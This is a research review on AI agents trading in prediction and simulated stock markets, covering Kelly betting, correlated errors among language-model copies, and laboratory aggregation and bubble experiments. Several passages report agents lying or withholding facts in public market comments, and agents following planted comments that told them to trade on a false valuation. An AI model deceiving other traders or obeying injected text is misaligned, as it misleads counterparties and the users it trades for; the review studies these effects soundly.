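Evidence from real markets suggests that prices don't fully recover from mistaken trades. Qin and Yang estimate that in the median of 6,223 Polymarket markets, about 45% of the price movement after a trade is permanent and the rest fades. They treat the permanent part as information, but it would also include any mistake that nobody corrects. Galanis cites a field experiment in which researchers randomly shocked prices in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect after 60 days.

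Caution is part of the reason traders don't fully correct a mistaken price. In the LMSR example with a price of 0.586, a trader with $100 and logarithmic utility would buy about 25 Yes contracts and stop at 0.644, roughly halfway back to 0.70. A trader with $1,000 would stop at 0.69. Both know the price is still too low when they stop, but they don't want to risk more money.

The same thing happens in a market where every trader uses the Kelly formula, because the price is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If agents with 20% of the money believe the chance is 85%, and everyone else correctly believes it is 70%, the price is 73 cents, which is three cents too high.

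Informed traders may also worry about what mistaken traders, or noise traders, will do next. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models an asset that pays a fixed, certain dividend and is always worth $1. Informed traders know this, but they have to sell after one period to buyers whose opinions they can't predict. If noise traders have pushed the price down to 90 cents, they might push it to 80 cents before the informed traders must sell. The informed traders therefore buy less than they would if they could wait. If half the traders are noise traders and the interest rate is 5%, a generation of noise traders that is ten cents more optimistic than usual raises the price by 4.8 cents.

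This risk is smaller in a prediction market because the contract has an end date. A trader who buys Yes at 60 cents when the chance is 70%, and can hold it to settlement, doesn't need other traders to change their minds. The risk matters more for contracts that settle months later, and for traders who may need their money before then. It also depends on whether agents' mistakes in different markets are related. De Long and colleagues point out that arbitrageurs can correct many small, unrelated errors by spreading their money across them, but an error across the whole market exposes them to one large risk.

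A further problem is that many professional traders use other people's money, which investors may withdraw after losses. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes a fund whose investors do not understand its trades and judge it by recent results. Suppose such a fund spends $100 on Yes contracts at 60 cents that are really worth 70 cents. Mistaken traders then push the price down to 50 cents, which reduces the fund's holdings to $83. If its investors withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost, the fund has $67 left. The expected return on a new purchase has risen from 17% to 40%, but the fund has a third less money to invest.

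Withdrawals like these leave traders least able to correct prices when the prices are most wrong. Some financial markets make this worse by requiring traders to put up more money when a position moves against them. A buyer on Polymarket pays the full price at the start and can lose no more than that, so a trader using its own money can wait out a bad price. A fund may not be able to wait, because its investors can still withdraw their money.

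Shleifer and Vishny considered whether a very large number of small traders could avoid these limits, since each would risk too little to need much caution. They thought this unrealistic because small traders usually lack the necessary knowledge. AI agents weaken that objection. Thousands of small accounts with good forecasts could correct a price that a few large funds would leave alone, unless the forecasts all had the same error.

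### Whether bad traders go broke

A common reply is that mistaken traders lose their money and stop affecting prices. De Long and colleagues trace this argument to the economist Milton Friedman, but in their own model noise traders can earn more than informed traders, because the risk noise traders create makes the asset cheaper and they hold more of it. This exception should not apply to prediction markets. Every Yes contract has a matching No contract, so traders as a group have no extra return to share, and those who buy overpriced contracts should expect to lose money.

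Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show how this can make a market more accurate over time. If a trader with belief q uses the Kelly formula at price p, its wealth changes by a factor of

q / p if the event happens, or (1 − q) / (1 − p) if it does not

This is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of probability. A trader gains influence in proportion to how much better its forecast was than the market's. For any series of outcomes, the market's total log error can then exceed the best trader's by at most the natural logarithm of 1 / w, where w is that trader's starting share of the money. If the best trader starts with 1% of the money, the limit is 4.6 in total, or 0.0046 per question over 1,000 questions.

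The guarantee depends on the way accurate forecasters bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that if an accurate forecaster doesn't use the Kelly formula, a worse one that does may end up with the money and make the market less accurate. This is a particular problem for AI agents whose bets contradict their forecasts.

An invented example shows how many mistakes an agent can survive. Suppose each event has a 60% chance of happening, Yes always costs 50 cents, and an agent stakes 20% of its money each time, which is the correct Kelly stake for buying Yes. The table shows the results over a long series of bets if the agent sometimes buys No instead.

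| Bets on the right side | Typical growth per bet | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +2.0% | Doubles in about 34 bets |
| 79% | +0.3% | Doubles in about 223 bets |
| 50% | −2.0% | Halves in about 34 bets |
| 0% | −5.9% | Halves in about 11 bets |

An agent that is always wrong loses its influence quickly. But an agent that picks the right side more than about 75% of the time keeps growing its bankroll, so it can be wrong on nearly a quarter of its bets and never go broke. Its orders still carry useful information because most of its bets are right.

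Agents that are right between 50% and 75% of the time push the price in the right direction on average, yet they gradually lose their money. The market would lose some information when they stopped trading. Smaller stakes would let more of them keep trading. If they staked 5% instead of 20%, they would need to be right only about 56% of the time.

Removing inaccurate traders can make prices less accurate. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) simulated a market with two traders, one who always believed an event had a 30% chance and one who always believed it had an 80% chance. The true chance was 60%. When both traders used full Kelly stakes, the one who believed 80% eventually got all the money, and the price settled at 0.80. When both staked only 1% of the Kelly amount, they both survived, and the average price was 0.60 because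 their errors were in opposite directions and offset each other.

*Far from the Madding Crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2016) shows that the second result is fragile. With two such traders, the average price generally does not match the true probability, and it can be less accurate than one of the traders' own beliefs. The match gets worse if the traders learn from past prices. If both traders' beliefs are too high, the one closer to the truth takes all the money and the price settles at that trader's belief, so competition does not correct an error that every trader makes.

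Losses also take time to remove mistaken traders. Suppose half the money in a closed market belongs to Kelly traders who correctly believe that each event has a 60% chance, and half to Kelly traders who believe 40%. The price starts at 50 cents, and the mistaken group's share of the money typically falls to a tenth after 27 contracts have settled. If traders bet on one contract at a time, this takes less than seven hours with 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts and more than two years with monthly ones. Losses therefore remove bad traders much more slowly from long-running political markets.

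All of these models assume that nobody adds money. In the example with a price of 50 cents, an agent that always buys No for $20 loses an average of $4 per bet. An owner who tops up the account to $100 before each bet can keep the agent betting $20 for as long as they are willing to cover the losses. Many people already accept small losses in exchange for entertainment.

An account going broke also doesn't remove the model behind it, which may be running many other accounts or may start again with a new customer's money. Losses improve the agents only if owners notice that bad decisions are causing them and replace the agent. At the growth rates in the table, an agent that is right half the time loses about 2% of its money per bet over the long run, but each bet gains or loses 20%, so an owner could watch dozens of bets and still be unable to tell a bad agent from an unlucky one.

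## Many agents making the same mistake

Ten copies of one language model can be worth fewer than two independent forecasters. In the main experiment on this question, a market of ten such agents answered questions no better than a single agent, and adding thirty more agents made no difference. Models from different companies share fewer errors than copies of one model, but they are still far from independent. It is less clear how many errors they share on real forecasting questions, partly because a common measure of shared error is high even for forecasters whose mistakes are unrelated.

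### Counting independent forecasters

Suppose each agent's forecast is typically off by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the average of ten forecasts is typically off by 3.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.70, the average is typically off by 8.5 points. With a thousand agents, the average would typically be off by 8.4 points at that correlation, compared with 0.3 points if the errors were independent.

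The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate. For N agents whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another, it is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Ten agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 / 7.3), and so are a thousand (1,000 / 700.3). Adding more agents never raises the number above 1 / r, where r is the correlation.

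Shared errors also occur outside language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines COVID-19 forecasts that the US government combined from many research teams. The combined forecast had 34% less error than a simple baseline, but combining independent, unbiased forecasts of similar quality would have cut the error by about 97%.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect on prices, because the price in a market of Kelly traders is the average of their probability estimates, weighted by wealth. If the thousand agents hold 20% of the money, their errors would typically move the price by 1.7 points at a correlation of 0.70, and by less than 0.1 points if the errors are independent.

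N_eff doesn't account for errors that are the same on every question, so a crowd with a high N_eff can still be badly wrong. If all the agents overstate the chance of every event by ten percentage points, that bias doesn't add to the correlation, and averaging the forecasts doesn't remove it.

### A market of identical models

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran markets of ten agents, all using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one correct and one incorrect answer. The market maker used a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with b = 100.

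In each of three rounds, the agents took turns to look at the price, choose an answer and state their confidence. A fixed formula then set the bet. If an agent's confidence c was above the price p of its chosen answer, the agent spent a fraction c − p of its money, up to 95%. Otherwise it did not bet. Each agent started with $100 and carried its gains and losses from one question to the next over 50 questions.

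The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70. The market got 67.6% of the questions right, while a single agent working alone got 70.2%. If ten agents were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. In this market, the agents tended to be all right or all wrong together. More agents did not help:

| Agents | Questions right | Effective number |
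|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

The 67.6% has a margin of error of about five points, and two other sets of runs with ten agents gave 68.0% and 70.4%, so the results don't show that the market did worse than one agent. It is safer to say that the market brought no gain, though that depends on comparing it with an agent outside the market. When Begin and colleagues chart what independent errors would look like, they use an error rate of 44% for the trading agents, but the agent working alone was wrong only 30% of the time. If trading really made the agents that much less accurate, the market was more accurate than its own members, but only about as accurate as a single agent working alone.

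Copying one another probably explains little of the correlation, even though the agents could see the price before answering. Llama agents that answered alone still had correlations of 0.59 in one set of runs and 0.65 in another.

A formula placed the bets, so the agents could not bet against their own forecasts the way the GPT models did in Pal and colleagues' experiment. The market still failed to beat a single agent, which leaves shared error as the main explanation. Overconfidence probably contributed. The agents usually stated 90% to 100% confidence whether they were right or wrong, so the size of a bet was a poor guide to which agent knew more.

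### Why copies of a model agree

Begin and colleagues trace the correlation to preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of answers, with one marked as better. They tested three models, each before and after this stage. Two belong to Tulu 3, an open family from the research institute AllenAI, and the third is a version of Llama 3 8B trained at Princeton.

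| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton figures probably overstate the effect, because the earlier version did little better than guessing, and random guesses do not correlate. The Tulu results are more convincing. A further training stage that rewarded Tulu 3 8B for answers a program could check raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.83.

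This is good evidence that preference optimisation makes copies of a model agree more often, but weaker evidence that it makes a market less accurate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts before this training and in 95% afterwards. A large crowd of copies would choose the right answer in both cases. The effective number falls because a single copy is now almost as accurate as the crowd, which is no less accurate than before. If the model favours the wrong answer both before and after training, the crowd is wrong both times.

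Experiments with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, support this reading. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation between copies of Llama from 0.85 to 0.54 and their accuracy from 71.2% to 69.3%. At 1.5, the correlation was 0.21 and accuracy was 61.9%. When agents in a market ran at a range of temperatures, the correlation was 0.45 instead of 0.60, and the market got 66.0% of questions right instead of 70.4%. Random answers lower the correlation without giving the market any new information.

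### Mixing models

Diversity helps if the agents know different things or reason in different ways. Begin and colleagues gave ten Llama agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. The roles cut the correlation between the agents from 0.60 to 0.44 and raised the effective number of independent agents from 1.6 to 2.1. The market got 73.2% of questions right, against 70.4% without roles, but both figures have margins of error above five percentage points.

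Using different models reduced the correlation most. Among Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4 models of similar size, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are still worth only about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports nearly the same result for nine language models on a text-labelling task, where a correlation of 0.39 made nine votes worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

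The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a less accurate model can be the better addition to a group. If a forecaster is typically off by 10 points, averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate forecaster whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with its own reduces the typical error only to 9.7 points. Averaging them instead with those of a forecaster that is typically off by 14 points, but whose errors are independent, reduces it to 8.6.

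Such partners may be hard to find among the best models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models on Helm, a public set of test results, pairs that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The corresponding figures for 349 open models on a HuggingFace leaderboard were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone, which explains part of the gap.

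Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the Helm data, this agreement was about five and a half points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, and about two points higher when both models came from the same company. Switching from one leading company's model to another's may therefore add less diversity than it seems to.

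Each trader has a reason to use the best model available, even if the market would be better off if traders used different models. When many choose the same one, researchers call the result an algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if that algorithm is better than any alternative each could use alone. The loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on it in a model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

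Prediction markets also give traders a reason to forecast differently from one another. An agent whose forecast matches everyone else's has little to gain from trading, because the price already reflects that forecast. When many agents make the same mistake, one that avoids it can profit by trading against them. This should encourage some owners to look for unusual models or data, provided they can tell when their agent is right to disagree with the price.

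### Whether the errors extend to real forecasts

Several features of Begin and colleagues' experiment make shared error look worse than it might be on Polymarket. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which selects questions that people often get wrong, and models learn many of the same misconceptions from the same texts. The agents could not look anything up. The market experiments used an 8B model from 2024, and no human traders could bet against the shared mistakes. The questions also had settled answers, whereas a forecaster estimates the chance of something that has not happened.

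*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

The 0.77 correlation is hard to interpret because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Both forecasters face the same outcome, so any surprise counts as an error for both. If every event had a true chance of 50% and two forecasters made unrelated mistakes of about 20 points around that figure, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86 by this measure. The comparison with people is fair only if the earlier research measured errors the same way.

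Spiro's more useful finding is that all three models leaned the same way, overstating the chance of Yes by 7 to 14 points on average. Those models are old and had no web search, but Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, found that the newer GPT-5.4 mini was also overconfident in Yes, even when it had news articles to read. They corrected its forecasts by pulling them towards 30%, more strongly for those above 30%. They chose the settings on Polymarket questions, then applied the same correction to FutureX, another forecasting benchmark, where the Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.201. Agents without such a correction could push up the price of Yes across many markets at once, though market makers could learn to allow for a consistent lean.

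Models from different providers also lean the same way in stock trading. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily calls on 24 large US stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously advised buying about 96% to 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the models had been equally accurate but independent. The analysis leaves out advice to hold a stock, so it misses cases in which one model was more cautious than the others.

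Some recent models make more similar forecasts than others. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave closely matching probabilities, while Grok 4 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting differed more. The best team of five forecasts the paper found had two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Teams were scored on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points, although Grok ranked only third by itself, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1.

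Good forecasters should often agree, so matching forecasts don't necessarily show that the models made the same mistake. The models also worked from research collected in advance, which may have made their forecasts more alike than those of agents that do their own searches. The team was chosen and scored on the same questions, so its advantage may shrink on new ones.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) offers further but weak evidence for diversity. A statistical model trained to combine forecasts from 15 language models gave more weight to models with unusual errors than to accurate ones. On 94 questions that resolved after the language models' training data ended, the combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so most of the improvement could have come from making the forecasts less extreme.

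Models' errors seem to overlap less with human traders' errors than with one another's. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, forecast 150 Kalshi markets without seeing the prices. The size of a model's errors correlated only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the market's. Some of the difference comes from the models' extra mistakes, since all ten were less accurate than the price overall, but the models also had some information of their own. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that on heavily traded markets, the most accurate mix of its AI forecast and the price gave the AI about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. AI agents could therefore add both information and new mistakes to the price in a market of human traders.

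### Shared news and shared prompts

Agents built on different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same article. Li and colleagues consider a simple case in which every document contributes its own independent error and each agent averages what it reads. The correlation between two agents' errors then equals the share of their documents that they have in common, so agents that share three quarters of their documents would have a correlation of 0.75.

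In the experiment, three copies of GPT-5.4 mini received up to 20 documents per question and discussed their forecasts. When all three read the same documents, a single round of discussion removed about three quarters of their disagreement and left their errors almost perfectly correlated. In another version, each agent had some documents the others didn't have. The table shows Brier scores before correction for the lean towards Yes.

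| Documents | What agents exchanged | Polymarket questions | FutureX questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Forecasts and reasons | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same | Reasons only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Partly different | Reasons only | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

Giving agents different documents clearly improved their forecasts on FutureX. On the Polymarket questions, hiding the other agents' numbers helped just as much as giving agents different documents. A market price is also a number without reasons, so the forecasts of trading agents that see it may converge in the same way.

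*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of shared news in a simulated market for one asset. When the agents had sound information, replacing random traders with AI agents brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

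Real news is rarely so uniform. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the damage came from following instructions. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models traded more alike, even after accounting for their shared response to mispricing. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Some of the remaining similarity may reflect sensible reactions to other information rather than shared error.

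There is little evidence on shared prompts. The best comes from Begin and colleagues, who cut the correlation by about a quarter by assigning roles, without changing the model. Customers of one trading platform could easily have the same model, news source and instructions, and a flaw in the instructions would then affect all their agents. The one-sided worked example in Pal and colleagues' prompt may have been such a flaw.

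People who consult the same models could also pick up their errors. Spiro tested this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but no significant effect remained after controlling for the movement of both towards the actual outcome. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the later forecasts were made only about two months after the launch, when few forecasters are likely to have relied on these tools.

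## Experiments with markets made up of AI agents

Researchers can measure the error in a laboratory market's price directly, because they decide what the contract is worth and what each trader knows. On a real exchange, nobody can say for certain what the price should have been. In laboratory markets, AI agents can often work out from a price change what another trader knows, but they usually fail when the answer depends on a longer chain of reasoning. In simulated stock markets, some models keep the price close to the true value and others produce bubbles.

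### Why the price should reach the right answer

Galanis tested whether AI agents can combine what they know by trading. Three agents bet on whether a company's profits would pass a target. The outcome depended on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether sales in one country were high enough, and each had a 50% chance of being a Yes. Each agent was told the answers to one or two of the questions. The agents knew which questions the others had answers to, but not what those answers were.

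Each agent starts with £1,000. They take turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, and trade with a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with b = 100. The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and eight models, from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the twelve teams used three copies of one model, and the other four mixed models.

Pooling the three agents' facts always gives the answer, but trading does not necessarily reveal it. Suppose two traders each see the result of a different coin toss, and a contract pays $1 if the coins match. Whatever result a trader sees, the chance of a match is still 50% given what that trader knows. At a price of 50 cents, neither has a reason to trade, so the price stays there even though together they know the answer.

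A contract is separable if traders cannot get stuck like this, whatever beliefs they start with. At any price that leaves the question open, some trader could have information that makes it worth moving the price, and the others can learn from whether it moves. All the contracts in the experiment are separable, and a theorem by the economist Ostrovsky shows that rational traders will bring the price of such a contract to its true value if they trade for long enough, whatever the starting price.

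### Four levels of difficulty

In the easiest version, each agent knows one of three facts, and the contract pays if at least two of them are Yes. In the markets that the agents played, all three were Yes. The first agent sees a Yes, so there is a 75% chance that the contract pays, and the agent should move the price to 0.75. It would have moved the price to 0.25 if it had seen a No, so the second agent can infer the first agent's fact from the price. The second agent also sees a Yes, so it knows the contract will pay and should move the price to 1.

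The hardest version is based on the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which players can see everyone's face except their own. Each agent knows two facts and is missing the third. The contract pays only if exactly two facts are Yes. All three are Yes, so it is worthless, and the agents should be able to work this out in three steps:

1. The first agent sees that facts 2 and 3 are Yes. The contract pays if fact 1 is No and fails if it is Yes, so the agent sets the price at 0.50. If it had seen two Nos, it would have known that the contract could not pay and set the price at 0. The others can therefore infer that fact 2 or fact 3 is a Yes.
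2. The second agent sees that facts 1 and 3 are Yes, and also leaves the price at 0.50. If fact 3 had been a No, the second agent would have inferred that fact 2 was a Yes. It would then have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. Leaving the price alone reveals that fact 3 is a Yes.
3. The third agent sees that facts 1 and 2 are Yes and has just learned fact 3. It knows that all three are Yes and should move the price to 0, for a profit of about £69.

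The table shows the median final price of the correct outcome in the first wave and, for comparison, the price the last agent would set if it used only its own facts.

| Version | Facts each agent knows | Contract pays if | Correct answer | Price from the last agent's facts alone | Median final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One | At least two are Yes | Yes | 0.75 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One | All three are Yes | No | 1 | Almost 1 |
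| Hard | One | All three are Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two | Exactly two are Yes | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The result in the easy version shows that agents learned something from one another's trades. The result in the medium version is weaker evidence of this, because the last agent's own fact is a No, which settles the question by itself. In the very hard version, the typical price was no better than it would have been if the last agent had ignored the others.

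The result in the hard version may partly reflect luck rather than successful reasoning. In the less capable teams, the price drifted towards about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard versions, although the contract was worth 1 in the hard version and 0 in the very hard one. All the facts were Yes in both, so these agents may just have bought the answer they had seen.

The medians also don't show how inaccurate some markets were. The average squared error in the first wave was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 0.50 would have scored. In over 19% of the very hard markets, the log error was above 20, so the final price put the chance of the correct outcome at less than one in 480 million.

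The agents lost an average of £46 each, whereas correct trading would have earned them £25. An LMSR pays traders for reducing its log error, so their average loss means that the average market ended further from the truth than it started. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that made money.

### Comments, planning and feedback

In half of the markets, agents could post public comments. Allowing comments had no detectable effect on accuracy, even though three honest comments would have been enough to work out the answer in any of these markets. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 0.8 in the log error, which averaged 5.2.

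The agents disclosed less in their public comments, which averaged 40 words, than in their private explanations, which averaged 84. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's fact, withheld it or lied about it. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and honest comments were more common in rounds 3, 6 and 9. But they were also more common in round 6 of markets that everyone knew would last nine rounds, and the first two agents did not become more honest on their last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. This suggests that the agents were reacting to the familiar numbers of those rounds and not planning ahead. However, the third agent always traded in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern could also come from trading third.

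Telling agents to maximise their profit over the whole market, not just the current round, made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to tell whether this instruction helped the typical market in the hard version. Extending the market from three rounds to six or nine also made no detectable difference. A likely explanation is that the agents could not use the longer goal or the extra rounds to plan. Theory predicts both results for perfectly rational traders too, but these agents were far from perfectly rational.

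In another 1,728 markets, the agents first read a summary of the earlier results. It listed each trader's capability, the difficulty of their market, and the most profitable place in the trading order, which had been third. Their accuracy did not improve, and they withheld and lied more in their comments. This is weak evidence that agents cannot learn from experience, because the summary contained nothing about how to infer other traders' facts from prices.

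### What more capable models changed

In the first wave, more capable teams had a lower average error. The improvement came almost entirely from avoiding very large errors, since capability had no clear effect on error in the median market. An agent's profit rose with its own score on an index of model capability and fell with its team's average score, so a capable agent earned most when it traded against weaker ones.

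Galanis ran 576 more markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares them with the four most capable teams from January.

| Result | Best January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: final price within 0.1 of the true value | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium: within 0.1 of the true value | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard: within 0.1 of the true value | 43.8% | 51.4% |
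| Very hard: within 0.1 of the true value | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Very hard: within 0.1 of 0.50 | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| Very hard: within 0.1 of the wrong answer | 9.0% | 10.4% |

Across all the January teams, 30.3% of the very hard markets ended close to the wrong answer. The more capable models mostly avoided that mistake but were no more likely to find the right answer. Whether a market ends near the wrong answer or near 0.50 matters a great deal to someone betting against it. A journalist who quotes a price of 0.50 learns nothing from it but isn't misled.

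A final price of 0.50 may reflect sensible distrust among the April models rather than an inability to follow the reasoning. The third agent can infer the missing fact only if it trusts that the second agent also followed the argument. If the second agent might have left the price at 0.50 out of confusion, the third has good reason to be cautious. A test could distinguish between these explanations by pairing one AI agent with two programs that always trade correctly, and telling the agent that they do.

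People find this kind of problem hard too. Galanis cites experiments by Kneeland in which 93% of people acted rationally, but only 22% could reason through four levels of what others would do. Page and Siemroth found that prices in 664 laboratory markets with human traders reflected less than half of the traders' private information. Galanis's own markets had no human traders, so these comparisons show that AI agents and people have similar difficulties, but not which would set better prices in the same market.

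When asked separately, each model could describe the dirty faces puzzle fairly accurately, but none seems to have recognised it when it was presented as a market about company profits.

### Bubbles in simulated stock markets

Economists have long used a simple stock market to study bubbles, because people in it tend to pay far more than the stock is worth even when they can calculate its value. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran a version with AI agents in *LLM Trading*. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each round, a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 rounds, traders can exchange each share for 14 units of cash. A share is worth 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash.

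Each market had 20 copies of one model. The researchers also ran 19 markets with people, mostly under the same conditions. The table shows the typical gap between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error.

| Traders | Typical error | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed near 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed near 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
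| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble and crash |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | Large bubble |

Even the worst model priced the shares much better than people did. The AI agents' strategies were also more alike than those of human traders. When Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of the six models in one market, the price stayed near 14 in two of three runs. A bubble formed in the third run, but it was smaller than in the average human market.

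Later experiments make AI agents look less stable. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) tested fourteen newer models and found human-like biases and bubbles, which changes to the prompt could reduce. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six agents forecast the next price and their forecasts determine the current one:

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

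The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest. The stock is worth 60, and if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so a forecast far above the stock's value can look almost correct.

In the original experiment, people produced bubbles in five of six markets. When each of the 15 models traded with copies of itself, four always produced bubbles, Qwen3-32B did so 40% of the time, and ten never did. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60.

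Those results did not predict what happened when the models traded together. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of the six had formed bubbles on their own, but bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs, some early and others after a long period of stable prices. The researchers tried only this one mixture of six models, so the rate could be very different with another mixture.

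Another experiment placed one capable agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always formed bubbles. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend. Gemini anticipated the other agents' forecasts and earned an average of 536 points per round, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents in its markets. Bubbles in its markets formed and burst faster than in markets with six Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious, which slowed the bubbles, but it earned only 320 points.

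A capable agent may not correct a price that it knows is wrong. If other traders are likely to push the price further in the wrong direction, the agent can earn more by joining them for a while. A known final payment, like the one in a prediction market, does not fully prevent bubbles. People in Henning and colleagues' markets overpaid for shares that they knew they would exchange for 14.

Some models also recognised the experiment. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes used the pricing formula, which was not in the prompt. Saxena and colleagues found no sign that models were copying the published human results, but knowing how the market worked probably helped Gemini exploit the Qwen agents.

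### Agents that follow instructions at a loss

The agents that switched strategy in those markets had been told to maximise their earnings. An agent told to follow a particular strategy may keep following it while losing money. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which GPT-4o played eight traders with different instructions. For example, a value investor was told to buy underpriced shares and sell overpriced ones, and a momentum trader was told to follow price trends. The agents reacted to prices and dividends but kept to their assigned strategies even when these lost money.

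A user's bad idea can become a steady source of mistaken trades, because an agent may keep following it when a human trader might abandon it after a few losses. If the strategy is the agent's stated goal, following it is not a mismatch between the agent's beliefs and its actions.

Instructions may also explain the price errors in this market. Each share was worth $28, based on an average dividend of $1.40 and 5% interest. The price rose towards $28 when trading began at $14, but when trading began at $56, the price stayed well above $28 for all 15 rounds, and many agents' estimates of the value also stayed too high.

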